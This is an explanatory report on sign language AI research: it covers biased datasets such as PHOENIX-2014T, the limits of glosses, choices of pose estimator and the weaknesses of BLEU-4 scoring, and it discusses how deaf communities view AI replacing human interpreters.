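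These rules made the data more useful for training. If contributors each use their own sign for an idea, the dataset may hold only a few examples of each version, which makes the category harder for a model to learn. But the rules disadvantage people whose signing varies in ways the project ruled out, who may include a person with another disability that affects movement, or a parent who signs with one hand while holding a child. A project that recruits deaf contributors still has to decide whose signing to include. Even a perfect collection of isolated signs could not replace PHOENIX-2014T, because translation requires whole sentences.

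### What glosses leave out

A gloss is a written label for a sign, usually a word from a spoken language in capital letters. Linguists write glosses next to a video so that readers who don't know the language can follow it. In the review, 51 of the 101 papers relied on glosses, either as the system's output or as an intermediate step. Thirty of them used glosses alone, 17 combined them with translations into a spoken language, and four combined them with other information, such as descriptions of a sign's form.

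Many translation systems worked in two stages. One model turned the video into glosses, and another turned the glosses into a sentence without access to the video. Suppose a signer signs SHOP CLOSED with raised eyebrows to ask whether a shop is closed. If the glosses record only the hands, the second model receives the same input for this question as for a statement, so it cannot distinguish the two.

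Glosses can also give different signs the same label, or one sign two labels. WLASL, a dataset of isolated American signs from the internet, combined labels from several websites. It uses PRESENT for both the sign meaning a gift and the sign meaning the current time, so a system can get full marks on WLASL without telling them apart. Desai and colleagues found the opposite error with DORM and DORMITORY, which were separate labels for an identical sign, so a system could recognise the sign and still lose marks. ASL Citizen and Sem-Lex avoid giving different signs the same label by numbering their glosses. For example, BOW_1 is a hair ornament and BOW_2 is an archer's bow.

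Bad labels can make a new method look better than it is. One 2023 paper in the review used similarities between English glosses to improve recognition, on the theory that signs with related meanings sometimes look alike. The paper relied mainly on data from the internet, including WLASL. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from linking duplicate labels such as DORM and DORMITORY, which would correct a flaw in the dataset rather than use a general property of sign languages.

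Müller, Jiang and colleagues (2022) note in *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* that signers do not generally read or write glosses, so a system that works with them is not immediately useful to signers. The paper describes the loss of information in glosses as "inherent and irrecoverable". Every gloss translation paper in its review used PHOENIX-2014T, so the field's usual labels and recordings reinforced each other.

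Desai and colleagues object that virtually no paper explained how its gloss system worked and that many treated glosses as translations, but they do not want to abolish glosses. Linguists design glosses for particular projects, and *Sign Language Translation with Sentence Embedding Supervision* (2025) notes that gloss annotations "widely differ from dataset to dataset". Two models with similar gloss-prediction scores on different datasets may therefore be doing different tasks.

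According to RWTH Aachen University's *The RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather Database of German Sign Language*, deaf and hard-of-hearing native signers wrote the PHOENIX glosses. Their skill should have reduced mistakes, but even a correct gloss leaves out information that the labelling scheme cannot record.

Eighteen papers in the review trained models to translate signing directly into spoken-language text, often using subtitles. This removes the gloss stage, but the subtitles and the signing do not always match, because a captioner or interpreter may miss something and an interpreter may add an explanation for the audience. In a signed music video, subtitles may give the lyrics accurately and still leave out the signer's artistry.

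Researchers have increasingly adopted gloss-free methods since then. The use of glosses has probably changed more than any other default that Desai and colleagues criticised. A major reason was that glossing is slow, expert work, which makes it expensive and limits the size of datasets.

### Models that learned from other movements

Most sign language datasets are too small to train a good model from scratch, so researchers borrow models trained on something else. In 34 of the 101 papers, the borrowed model was a pose estimator, which locates points such as the wrists and knuckles in each video frame. The result is something like a moving stick figure, which takes up less space than video and partly conceals the signer's identity.

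Developers trained these estimators on videos of actions and gestures, where small differences between handshapes matter less than in signing. Some sign language researchers then simplify the output further. MediaPipe, a popular estimator, locates points on the face, but OpenHands, a 2021 toolkit for sign language recognition, recommended a smaller selection of points with no information about facial expression, even for continuous signing. A system that receives only those points cannot detect raised eyebrows, however much data its developers give it.

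Researchers who worked from ordinary video made similar choices. Of their 59 papers, 42 used pretraining, 24 of them on data that contained no signing. The usual sources were the image dataset ImageNet and Kinetics, a collection of videos of human actions. Earlier work by Desai and others had found that models pretrained on Kinetics recognised isolated signs no better than chance. The other 18 papers used signing data for pretraining, mostly British or American, but the researchers often then tested their models on a different sign language.

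None of the 101 papers measured what biases a model had inherited from its pretraining. Some compared different kinds of pretraining, but only by overall score, which would not show worse performance on particular signs.

In 2026, O'Brien and colleagues made a systematic comparison of pose estimators. They trained the same translation system on PHOENIX-2014T with eight estimators in turn, repeating the training three times for each. They also counted how often each estimator lost a hand in 20 PHOENIX videos. Finally, they examined 15 signs from a Swiss dataset of deaf signers in which one hand or arm partly hides the other. The results for five of the estimators were as follows:

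| Pose estimator | Translation compared with MediaPipe | Signing frames with left / right hand missing | Overlapping signs captured acceptably |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaPipe | – | 20% / 24% | 11 of 15 |
| OpenPose | About the same | 8% / 4% | 10 of 15 |
| AlphaPose | Better | 0% / 0% | 6 of 15 |
| SDPose | Better | 0% / 0% | 7 of 15 |
| Sapiens | Better | 0% / 0% | 15 of 15 |

O'Brien and colleagues call MediaPipe the de facto standard for this work, yet it lost each hand in at least a fifth of the frames in which that hand was signing. Four of the other seven estimators, including one not in the table, led to better translations. (A figure of 0% means that the estimator always guessed where the hand was, even if it guessed wrongly.)

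Speed partly justifies using MediaPipe. On an ordinary processor, it handled about 20 times as many frames per second as Sapiens. But on a graphics processor, which most AI researchers have, AlphaPose was about seven times as fast as MediaPipe and gave better translations. Habit and ease of installation are therefore probably part of why MediaPipe is popular. O'Brien and colleagues have released code that makes it easier to switch.

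The study's fifteen signs are too few to rank the estimators reliably, and its translation test used PHOENIX-2014T, whose flaws the researchers acknowledge. The translation results are good evidence that the usual choice was not the best available, but because they are averages, they do not show which signers it serves worst.

### Communication barriers as the reason for research

Before choosing data or a model, researchers decide what problem to solve. In 64 of the 101 papers, the main aim was to overcome communication barriers between deaf people and hearing society. Desai and colleagues agree that these barriers are a central part of deaf people's lives, but they object to how papers describe them and how much of the field's attention goes to them.

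Deaf and hearing people often have a language in common, because many deaf people read and write the local spoken language, but many papers suggest they have none. Papers also describe signing as deaf people's natural or primary means of communication, which overlooks the many who never had the chance to learn it. One paper says that deaf people may feel isolated or develop mental health problems when they meet communication barriers. Desai and colleagues reply that most deaf people already have ways of dealing with hearing people, and that new technology will at first add little to these. A paper that ignores this can exaggerate the benefit of a modest technical gain.

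In *Definition drives design*, Newman-Griffis, Rauchberg and colleagues (2022) raise the related objection that sign language gloves and translation technology tend to make deaf people responsible for access, while hearing people can keep communicating as they always have.

How researchers frame the problem also affects what they build. If they see the problem as hearing people not understanding signing, the obvious solution is to translate signing into speech or text. A few papers in the review instead studied sign languages for their own sake, for instance by identifying the components of signs or predicting how much a sign resembles its meaning. Desai and colleagues want more of this work, which could contribute to the scientific understanding of language.

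The evidence for this part of the review is weaker than for the rest. Sixty-four papers had a certain motivation, and Desai and colleagues say that in their reading most of these misdescribed deaf people, but they give no separate count. They praise one paper for limiting its claims to barriers in science and technology education and designing a method to match. Working on translation is also reasonable because, as Ni and colleagues point out, human interpreters can be expensive, hard to schedule or unavailable.

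The same framing still appears in newer work. *iLSU-T* (2025), which presents the first dataset for automatic processing of Uruguayan Sign Language, offers automatic translation as a way to reduce the "communication gap between signers and listeners". *A multitask transformer to sign language translation using motion gesture primitives* (Mendoza López, Rodriguez and Martínez, 2025) begins by calling the absence of effective communication the deaf population's main social gap. It also describes glosses as "native written projections" and PHOENIX-2014T as one of the most robust datasets for translation. These are three of the habits that Desai and colleagues criticised, although a single paper cannot show how common they remain.

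### What researchers used in 2025 and 2026

PHOENIX-2014T is still the most commonly used dataset for sign language translation, according to *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026). Ni and colleagues catalogued 120 datasets covering 35 sign languages and selected five widely used ones to compare systems: PHOENIX-2014T, the Chinese dataset CSL-Daily, How2Sign, YouTube-ASL and OpenASL.

Recent papers on new translation systems often use other datasets alongside PHOENIX-2014T. For example, *SignMouth* (2025), whose system uses mouth movements, added How2Sign. *HATL* (2026) added two datasets, one of them medical signing by a single person. *Target-Side Paraphrase Augmentation for Sign Language Translation with Large Language Models* (2026) added datasets in Greek and Argentinian sign language. A poor result on a second dataset at least gives readers a reason to doubt a high score on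 PHOENIX-2014T's weather forecasts.

In three of the five datasets that Ni and colleagues compared, people signed translations of speech or text. These are PHOENIX-2014T; CSL-Daily, for which ten people signed set phrases about daily life; and How2Sign, for which 11 signers translated instructional videos in a studio. YouTube-ASL and OpenASL are much more varied. YouTube-ASL has almost 1,000 hours of online video and more than 2,500 signers, and OpenASL has 288 hours and about 220 signers. YouTube-SL-25 is larger still, with 3,207 hours in 25 sign languages.

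Researchers have continued to build datasets from television. CSL-News, from 2025, contains 1,985 hours of Chinese broadcast news, and the Uruguayan dataset also uses interpreted video. The field now has far more signing to learn from, but Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues conclude that most large-scale data still come from broadcast interpreting rather than conversation.

Even critics of the field's habits depend on PHOENIX-2014T. Ranum and colleagues, who argue against the usual way of scoring translations, tested their ideas on it and on CSL-Daily because they needed glosses, which no other translation benchmark had. CSL-Daily is harder to obtain because users must sign an agreement. YouTube-ASL supplies only video identifiers, so part of the dataset disappears whenever an owner deletes a video. Most researchers probably wouldn't switch to a dataset of deaf people's everyday signing unless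 it were about as easy to download and use as PHOENIX-2014T. Its makers would also need the consent of everyone whose face appears in it.

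## Scoring sign language translation by word overlap

Researchers who test a translation system on PHOENIX-2014T, the dataset of interpreted weather forecasts, almost always report a BLEU-4 score. It measures how many words and short phrases the system's output shares with a reference translation, in this case a transcript of what the German presenter said. The calculation is quick and anyone can repeat it. But it doesn't use the video, so a system can raise its score by getting better at predicting what forecasters usually say.

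### How BLEU-4 works

BLEU stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy". In an invented example, the reference is "tomorrow it will rain in the north of the country", and a system outputs "in the north of the country expect rain tomorrow". The calculation goes as follows:

1. Count how many words of the output also appear in the reference. Eight of the nine do, the exception being "expect". (A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the reference.)
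2. Do the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The matches are 5 of 8, 4 of 7 and 3 of 6.
3. Multiply the four fractions and take the fourth root, which gives 0.631.
4. Apply a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. Here it has nine words instead of ten, so the penalty is *e*^(1 − 10/9), or 0.895.

The result is 0.565, which researchers usually multiply by 100. In general,

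BLEU-4 = 100 × *BP* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *p*ₙ is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that match the reference. *BP*, the brevity penalty, is 1 for outputs at least as long as the reference and *e*^(1 − *r*/*c*) for shorter ones, with *r* the length of the reference and *c* that of the output.

| Output | Right meaning? | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "it will rain in the north of the country tomorrow" | Yes | 90.4 |
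| "in the north of the country expect rain tomorrow" | Yes | 56.5 |
| "tomorrow it will rain in the south of the country" | No | 65.8 |

The two correct translations are 34 points apart, and the incorrect one, which puts the rain in the wrong half of the country, scores higher than one of them. In practice, researchers add up the matches across a whole test set before calculating the score, so some of these oddities average out, but not for a system that consistently words things differently from the reference.

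Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, measured this effect on PHOENIX-2014T. They had a language model reword the outputs of four translation systems, and every system's score fell by more than half. The best system's score dropped from 28.2 to 12.7. When the team added ten paraphrases of each reference, the same reworded outputs scored 34.2, but PHOENIX-2014T comes with only one reference per clip.

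### Why the field adopted it

BLEU came from translation between spoken languages, but sign language translation also produces ordinary text, so researchers could use the formula unchanged. In *Findings of the First WMT Shared Task on Sign Language Translation (WMT-SLT22)*, Müller, Ebling and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that nobody had validated any automatic metric for this purpose, but considered many existing ones "reasonable to use" when the output is a spoken language. Yazdani and colleagues trace the use of BLEU for sign language to a 2018 paper by Necati Cihan Camgöz and others, which also introduced the PHOENIX-2014T dataset. Later researchers needed both BLEU and this dataset to compare their systems with earlier ones.

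The alternative is to have people who understand both languages rate the translations. The 2022 competition did this for translation from Swiss German Sign Language into German, and its results gave BLEU some support. BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.51 with the human ratings, compared with 0.31 for BLEURT, a metric that uses a trained model to compare meaning. But there were only seven systems, and all of them were terrible. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best two averaged about 2, while human translations averaged 87. The few sentences that the systems got right were very short, such as the German for "until next week". Matching words may be a good way to recognise a correct stock phrase, but these results are weak evidence of how well BLEU ranks better systems on longer sentences.

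### Hiding the signer's hands and face

Ranum and colleagues tested how much of a BLEU-4 score depends on the signing. They ran six published systems on PHOENIX-2014T and on CSL-Daily, the Chinese dataset of everyday phrases. Five had been trained without glosses, the written labels for signs, while the sixth, SingleStream, had also learned from them. The team then reran the systems after hiding the signer's hands, face or both, shuffling the video frames, or replacing the visual information with random noise.

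On PHOENIX-2014T, three of the gloss-free systems kept 80% to 83% of their score with both hands hidden. Hiding the face lowered scores more, leaving all six systems with 53% to 68%. With the hands and face both hidden, the five gloss-free systems still scored about 7.3 points on average. That is almost three times the 2.5-point gap between the best and worst of the six systems' normal scores, which range from 21.1 to 23.6.

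Ranum and colleagues overstate their result when they say a system scores 7.3 points "while reading none of the signing". The masks followed the outline of the hands, so their shape could still reveal the handshape, and the arms were visible. When the team repeated the test with rectangular masks, the share of their normal scores that the systems kept fell by about ten percentage points. By a rough calculation, that would leave them about five points, still twice the difference between the best and worst systems.

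The results with only the hands hidden are harder to interpret because signers often mouth words as they sign, and the interpreters' mouths were still visible. The systems may have been reading lips rather than guessing, although a system that relies on lip-reading would probably do badly with a deaf person who mouths less. When noise replaced the visual information, no system scored more than 1.2 points, so all of them use the video in some way.

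Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that a gain of a point or two in BLEU-4 doesn't show better understanding of signing. Such a gain could also be due to chance. PHOENIX-2014T has only 642 test sentences, and the margin of error on each system's score is a little over two points either way, about as large as the whole range of scores.

### Points for predictable words

About 37% of the systems' BLEU-4 points, or roughly eight points on PHOENIX-2014T, came from function words such as "in", "the" and "and". These words are easy to predict because ten of them make up 76% of the function words in the test sentences. On PHOENIX-2014T, when the systems received noise instead of signing, they still produced 69% as many correct function words as they did with signing. For content words, such as nouns and verbs, the figure was 7% to 16% across the two datasets.

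Ranum and colleagues argue that many function words have no counterpart in the signing. The German test sentences contain 1,155 prepositions and similar words, while the glosses for the same clips contain 57. This gap exaggerates how much a translator would have to make up, because glosses can omit what a signer shows by where the hands go, such as one thing being above another. Still, a system can clearly get many of these words right without seeing them signed.

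Systems also score higher on sentences they have seen in training. In the PHOENIX-2014T test set, 31 sentences occur word for word in the training data. The systems averaged 52.5 on these and 21.4 on the rest.

### Scoring by questions and answers

As an alternative, Ranum and colleagues propose something like a reading comprehension test. A language model extracts each piece of information from the reference translation and writes multiple-choice questions about it. For a forecast that a few cloud fields are coming, the questions include what is coming and how many. Each question has one correct answer, four wrong ones and a "not stated" option. The model discards questions that it can't answer from the reference, that it can answer without any text, or that have more than one right answer. It then answers the remaining questions using only the system's translation, and the score is the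 percentage it gets right. PHOENIX-2014T yields about 5,900 questions, and scoring another system takes two or three minutes on one graphics processor.

The two methods gave these results:

| System | PHOENIX-2014T: BLEU-4 | PHOENIX-2014T: questions | CSL-Daily: BLEU-4 | CSL-Daily: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2RL | 21.2 | 52.6% | 7.0 | 11.6% |
| CiCo | 23.6 | 56.2% | 12.0 | 27.1% |
| FLA-LLM | 21.1 | 55.0% | 16.9 | 41.2% |
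| GFSLT-VLP | 22.2 | 53.5% | 10.9 | 22.7% |
| SignCL | 22.7 | 53.8% | 10.9 | 21.2% |
| SingleStream (learned from glosses) | 23.5 | 65.5% | 28.2 | 61.6% |

On PHOENIX-2014T, the five gloss-free systems are so close that their margins of error overlap. SingleStream is 9.3 percentage points ahead of the best of them, although its BLEU-4 score is just below CiCo's. BLEU-4 does not always miss this difference. On CSL-Daily, SingleStream is far ahead on BLEU-4 too. It also had the highest published BLEU-4 score on PHOENIX-2014T, 27.6, and lost its lead only when Ranum and colleagues ran all the systems themselves.

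Testa, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *SLU-2K*, independently built a similar test, with 2,350 questions from the same two datasets. They compared two other gloss-free systems on PHOENIX-2014T, with close BLEU-4 scores of 25.7 and 24.3. One system's translations gave the right answer to 75.2% of the questions, and the other's to 68.5%. The gap was widest for numbers, such as temperatures, at 78% against 67%. On CSL-Daily, the better system's translations gave the right answer to only a quarter of the questions about numbers. Gloss-free systems therefore differ in quality, and two with similar BLEU-4 scores can differ more in how much meaning they preserve.

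### A point in favour of glosses

SingleStream was trained with glosses, so its lead in conveying the message is awkward for critics of glosses and surprising if glosses lose so much. Desai and colleagues objected to the field's uncritical reliance on them, and *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* found that researchers often failed to discuss the limits of glosses openly.

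A likely explanation is that glosses are useful for training even though they are a poor substitute for the signing itself. A system trained only on whole sentences can improve by learning how forecasts usually go. Glosses also identify the signs in the clip, which should push the system to use the video. Two other studies fit this explanation. *Grounding or Guessing?* (2025) found that systems invented more content when they relied less on the video, and that the link was especially strong for gloss-free systems. Yazdani and colleagues used a language model to check 642 translations from each of four systems. It classified 24 of the gloss-based system's translations as almost entirely invented, compared with 59, 69 and 177 for the three gloss-free systems.

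This is still weak evidence for glosses in general. SingleStream is only one system, and its code came from a different source than its five rivals' code, so something other than glosses may explain its lead. The questions may also favour it, because they are mostly about nouns, numbers and descriptions, which glosses record fairly well. Weather forecasts rarely depend on the raised eyebrows that turn a statement into a question, so a gloss-trained system could do well on this test and still miss much of an ordinary conversation. The result does not affect Desai and colleagues' objection to treating glosses as translations.

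### How good the questions are

The new method depends on a language model at every stage, and most of the evidence for it comes from text. Ranum and colleagues first tested it on sentences that people had reworded without changing the meaning. Its scores were six to seven times as stable as BLEU-4's, relative to the gap between matching and unrelated sentences. They also tested it on pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but different meanings. Given one true paraphrase and one altered sentence, the new method would rank the paraphrase higher 83% of the time, compared with 61% for BLEU-4. When they compared both metrics with human rankings of spoken-language translation systems, the new method's advantage was usually too small to be certain.

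For sign language, the check was much smaller. One person read translations of 50 items, half from each dataset, and answered the same questions as the model. The person and the model agreed on 46. In the other four cases, the person chose "not stated" but the model picked an answer, so the metric scores translations slightly too high. Language models may also give higher marks to text like their own. Those that Yazdani and colleagues used as judges tended to mark translations higher after another model had reworded them. Questions about specific facts should be less affected by this than an overall mark for quality, but nobody has shown that for sign language.

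Because the questions are based on the reference, a faithful translation still loses marks for anything the presenter said but the interpreter left out.

The strange results with hidden hands persist under the new score. On PHOENIX-2014T, the systems kept 64% to 80% of their question score when both hands were hidden, while systems with the same designs kept only 4% to 16% on CSL-Daily. Much of the problem therefore seems to lie in PHOENIX-2014T itself, whose forecasts are narrow and repetitive. A better metric alone would not make it a good test.

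### Signers the system has never seen

The usual PHOENIX-2014T test has another weakness, which is that the same nine interpreters appear in the training and test data. *Rethinking Sign Language Translation* examined three gloss-free systems in nine rounds. In each round, the researchers tested on one interpreter, used another for tuning and trained on the other seven. The average BLEU-4 scores fell sharply:

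| System | Usual test | Unseen interpreters |
|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 10.53 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 10.24 |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 4.18 |

SignCL, the best system on the usual test, became the worst. In one round, it translated almost every input into the same sentence, which announced the forecast for Saturday, November 29.

Some rounds had less training data than the standard test provides, which could explain part of the fall. It can't explain all of it, because GFSLT-VLP scored only 13.95 in a round that had more. SignCL's collapse is weaker evidence about new signers, because the researchers kept the original training settings and a system that repeats one sentence may simply have trained badly.

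On CSL-Daily, SignCL's scores went up instead, from 22.62 on the usual test to at least 35 in every round that the researchers completed with a new signer. This happened because CSL-Daily has different people sign the same sentences, so nearly every sentence in the new tests was also in the training data. The researchers therefore recommend testing on new sentences as well as new signers.

BLEU-4 was still useful here. It is unreliable for judging differences of one or two points, but a fall from 21 to 10 is hard to explain by word choice.

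### Whether deaf signers have judged the results

Deaf signers have had little part in the debate about scoring. The four evaluators in the 2022 competition were trained sign language interpreters and native speakers of German. Testa and colleagues had 20 people check more than a fifth of their questions, but they do not report whether any of these people were deaf. The checkers rated the questions and did not watch the signing. Ranum and colleagues relied on one judge who read text, some of it in English translation. Yazdani and colleagues used no human judges, which they attribute to a lack of available native signers.

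Researchers can find deaf evaluators, at least on a modest scale. For *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (2025), researchers hired 13 native deaf signers of Swiss German, French and Italian sign languages to rate systems that translate text into signing, and collected 11,471 ratings. The evaluators agreed with one another less than those in an earlier study of translation into text. The researchers suspect this is because nobody has clearly defined what makes a good translation into a sign language. Deaf evaluators would therefore need clear instructions, as would any other evaluators.

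It is well established that a system can earn BLEU-4 points by predicting likely words, and that small gains are weak evidence of how well it understands signing. Harm to deaf people is an inference from this. None of these studies observed anyone using a translation system, and the organisers of the 2022 competition considered the systems of the time unusable in practice. A deaf patient could, for example, sign a dose to a pharmacist and the system could produce a fluent sentence with the wrong number. The pharmacist would have no reason to doubt it, and the patient might never see the text. To measure the harm, researchers would have to let deaf people sign what they want to say, show them the translations, and compare their judgments with the systems' BLEU-4 scores.

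## AI in place of interpreters, and the call for Deaf-led research

Most benchmarks for sign language AI test translation from signing into text, but the first systems to reach the public in Britain translate text into signing. Signapse's press release *Real-Time Accessibility* (2026) describes a lifelike computer-generated figure that signs arrivals, delays and platform changes for rail passengers. Such figures are usually called signing avatars, though Signapse calls its own a "digital signer". In a discussion paper, the British Deaf Association (2025) judged that translation into British Sign Language (BSL) appeared to work in narrow settings such as station displays. Translation from BSL into English was not yet available to the public, and the association expected live two-way interpreting to come last.

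In her article on AI and deaf people's language rights, De Meulder fears that governments and institutions will use AI systems to cut back on human interpreters, and that deaf people will lose rights that took them decades to win.

### Interpreting as the model of access

Over more than four decades, sign language interpreting in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand has grown from volunteer charity work into a profession. De Meulder argues that institutions there have come to equate an interpreter's presence with access, and that this has influenced AI in two ways.

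Interpreting influences sign language AI through both its data and its goal. Much of the available signing data is interpreted television. And if access means having an interpreter, the obvious product is an artificial one, and the obvious test is whether it is as good as a human. De Meulder objects to this comparison because she thinks the technology should support the ways deaf people already communicate, which include writing and captions as well as signing. For example, a dictionary that people could search by signing a word would not compete with interpreters.

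The British Deaf Association similarly objects to the industry's focus on translating English into BSL. It sees this as a political choice, based on the idea that deaf people mainly need to receive messages from the English-speaking majority.

For systems that take signing as input, Desai and colleagues' review strongly supports the argument about data. Some systems that generate signing also draw on interpreters. Signapse says it builds its signers from "extensive video recordings of professional interpreters". The argument about goals is harder to establish, because developers also build translators for spoken languages, where nobody regards interpreting as the main form of access. They might have chosen the same goal anyway.

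De Meulder also extends the idea of linguistic subordination to technology. She points out that deaf people already adjust their signing for interpreters, and that deaf children in mainstream schools may learn much of their signing from an interpreter. AI could require a second set of adjustments, and the people best able to make them would probably be those who already benefit most from interpreters.

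efsli, the European forum of sign language interpreters, similarly warns that AI trained on formal television interpreting could push signers towards one standard form. Its members' jobs are at stake, which gives them a reason to oppose the technology, but the point about narrow data doesn't depend on their motives. For now, subordination to sign language AI is a prediction. Researchers could test it by recording the same people signing to a friend and then to a translation system.

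### "Slippery slope rights"

De Meulder uses the term "slippery slope rights" for a pattern in which deaf communities reject a measure because of its limitations, but it gradually becomes normal anyway. Her example is video remote interpreting, in which a hospital connects a patient to an interpreter on a screen instead of bringing one into the room. Deaf people objected that the technology was unreliable, made it hard to establish trust and threatened their privacy. Citing studies from 2019 and 2022, she says healthcare providers now consider video remote interpreting acceptable in some medical situations.

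Hospitals' acceptance of video remote interpreting doesn't mean that patients are satisfied with it. *Nothing about us without us* (2025), an international survey of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, found that some participants cited problems with it when explaining their views on sign language technology. But the European Union of the Deaf's *Report on the implementation of the European Accessibility Act* (2025) lists video remote interpreting among four acceptable ways to provide customer support when no interpreter is physically present. Opposition may have worn down, as De Meulder's term suggests, or people may object less when they are buying a phone than when they are in hospital.

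The precedent is also limited because a remote interpreter is still a person, who can ask a patient to repeat something. Replacing the interpreter with software would be a much bigger change than having them work by video.

De Meulder expects AI to follow the same path, starting with train announcements and moving on to healthcare and the courts. As evidence of the early steps, she reports that some European countries increasingly direct young deaf adults to speech-to-text apps, including in education, when their allotted interpreting hours run out or no interpreter is free. She calls this evidence "anecdotal" and gives no figures.

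Her article also describes an imagined day in the life of a well-educated deaf person. In one scene, the person asks for a qualified interpreter at a hearing about workplace discrimination, but the court supplies AI translation to save money.

Signapse says that human professionals "remain essential" in medical, legal and highly sensitive settings. The British Deaf Association quotes the company's plans to expand into education and "healthcare information", among other areas. Translating a leaflet about flu vaccines is very different from interpreting a diagnosis, and the leaflet's publisher can have a deaf translator check the translation before releasing it. But a hospital that has bought a system for leaflets may be tempted to try it at the reception desk.

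### Shortages and cost

The usual justification for AI is that there are too few interpreters, but the evidence De Meulder surveys is mixed. Sweden faces shortages as many interpreters retire, and Germany is short of them too, but Finland's market is saturated and interpreters there worry about finding work. Even where interpreters are available, a person may have only a fixed allowance of hours. Someone who has used it up needs a larger budget, and training more interpreters would not help.

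However, human interpreting services are inadequate in many places. In May 2025 the European Union of the Deaf consulted deaf representatives from eight countries. Croatia and Romania had no video relay service, which lets a deaf person make a phone call through an interpreter. In several countries, banks would not let customers block a lost card through an interpreter because their security rules excluded third parties. Without AI, a deaf person with a stolen card may therefore have no service at all. The organisation's proposed solution is to require governments to provide relay services around the clock.

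Cost is the other pressure to replace interpreters with AI. Companies increasingly present avatars as cost-effective alternatives to professional interpreters, according to *Sign language in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, CNLSE's summary of a book on AI that the European Union of the Deaf published in 2025. The British Deaf Association asks whether anyone is comparing the costs and benefits fairly. An hourly price leaves out the consequences of mistakes, for instance, and it is unclear who would be liable for a mistranslation.

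In earlier work, De Meulder criticised governments for using interpreters as a quick fix for inclusion. Developers now regularly cite that work to justify building AI tools.

### What the European Accessibility Act requires

According to De Meulder, the European Accessibility Act, which has applied since 28 June 2025, requires broadcasters and others to make their content accessible through measures such as sign language translation. She says people often cite this requirement, along with the shortage of interpreters, to justify developing avatars for live television.

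The European Accessibility Act (*Directive (EU) 2019/882*, 2019) does not require broadcasters to provide signing. It requires services that give access to television to ensure that features such as subtitles and sign language interpretation are "fully transmitted". These services must pass on any signing that comes with a programme, but they need not produce it. The European Union of the Deaf reads the Act the same way and criticises the omission.

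A separate law, the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, covers the accessibility of the programmes themselves. In *EUD Advocates for Deaf Sign Language Users at AccessibleEU Event*, the European Union of the Deaf complains that this law places no concrete obligation on broadcasters and streaming platforms to provide sign language. Individual countries can set stricter rules. The European Commission is due to complete an evaluation of the directive by 19 December 2026, according to the organisation's *EUD Releases Report on the Implementation of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive*.

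The Accessibility Act says that when a product or service uses sound, it should offer an alternative that does not require hearing. Text can satisfy this and is usually the simplest option, so a company that only wanted to comply with the Act would have more reason to add subtitles than to buy a signing avatar. The European Union of the Deaf objects to accepting text as the alternative because many deaf signers find complex written language difficult.

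Accessibility law can still help to sell avatars. Signapse's press release for a German version, planned for September 2026, mentions Germany's accessibility rules and a "structural shortage". AccessibleEU, the EU's accessibility resource centre, also presents a system that translates speech into signing through avatars as good practice on its page *AI-Powered Sign Language Interpreter*. De Meulder overstates what the Act demands, but she seems to be right that regulation and interpreter shortages have become part of the case for avatars.

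### Why some deaf people want AI

After De Meulder gave a talk on the ethics of sign language AI, a highly educated deaf person told her that AI "might finally free us from this system", meaning human interpreting. The person added that saying so publicly "would cause a storm". De Meulder has heard the same from others in similar positions.

One of their reasons is privacy, since an interpreter at a medical appointment learns private things about the patient. Another is what researchers call access labour. The deaf person may have to arrange the booking, explain the subject beforehand, keep watching the interpreter and deal with the interpreter's insecurities. Strangers sometimes take the interpreter for a relative or carer, or blame the deaf person for a clumsy translation. One study that De Meulder cites found that working with interpreters was among the main causes of impostor syndrome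 in deaf academics.

A speech-to-text app is usually free and available at any hour. Its user avoids being judged by another person, though the app may be biased because of its training data. Using one attracts little attention because hearing people also talk to their phones. The British Deaf Association thinks translating large numbers of government and company websites could be a "tremendous" step forward.

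Using AI instead of an interpreter may not give the user more privacy, because a technology company may receive the conversation. De Meulder notes that it is often unclear how such companies store the data or whether they train models on it. Apps also have trouble with background noise, regional accents and the speech of some deaf people. One deaf participant in the British Deaf Association's discussions asked whether an AI interpreter could answer questions. Human interpreters learn to interrupt when something is unclear, and a system that cannot do so may make a mistake without indicating uncertainty.

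These benefits also go mainly to people who read the local language well. De Meulder worries that if governments hear that successful deaf professionals prefer an app, they may cut interpreting for people who cannot follow captions or afford a good phone. She thinks this is partly why deaf people who would gladly do without interpreters stay quiet.

*Nothing about us without us* also found that opinions seemed to depend on whether interpreters were available. Some participants feared that technology would replace interpreters, while others saw a use for it when there was no interpreter. Picron, Van Landuyt and Omardeen, whose 2024 interviews with deaf users in Europe De Meulder cites, found more detailed preferences:

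| Feature of the exchange | AI more suitable | Interpreter more suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | One-way | Two-way |
| Length | Short | Long |
| Impact | Low | High |
| Timing | Spontaneous | Planned in advance |

Announcing a platform change is clearly a job for AI, while a court hearing calls for a human interpreter. An accident at night is harder to classify, because the conversation matters a great deal but nobody could have booked an interpreter in advance.

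### What deaf organisations have asked for

For years, Deaf organisations have questioned who decides how signing technology is used. The world bodies for deaf people and sign language interpreters expressed concern in a joint statement about how public authorities were choosing where and when to use avatars (WFD and WASLI, 2018). The European Union of the Deaf said in July 2025 that AI must remain "optional and supplementary" and should never replace interpreters. The British Deaf Association is neither for nor against AI signing in principle, but it wants a framework for quality and safety, with deaf signers as "primary, non-tokenistic decision-makers".

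*AI and British Sign Language* (2025), a page from RNID, a British charity for deaf people, says that the wider BSL community has not had a meaningful part in developing the technology. The charity suggests that most people might accept an avatar for transport information but perhaps not for a cancer diagnosis. It plans a public dialogue with signers about such questions and describes the dialogue as the first of its kind in the world. A government-backed programme will pay half the cost, and in December 2025 RNID was still looking for partners to fund the rest. By early 2026, avatars were already signing train information on the national network.

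### SignGPT

In January 2025, the University of Surrey's press release *SignGPT* announced £8.45 million of public funding for a system to translate between BSL and English in both directions. The same month, De Meulder criticised the project because all its principal investigators were hearing and its data included interpreted broadcasts.

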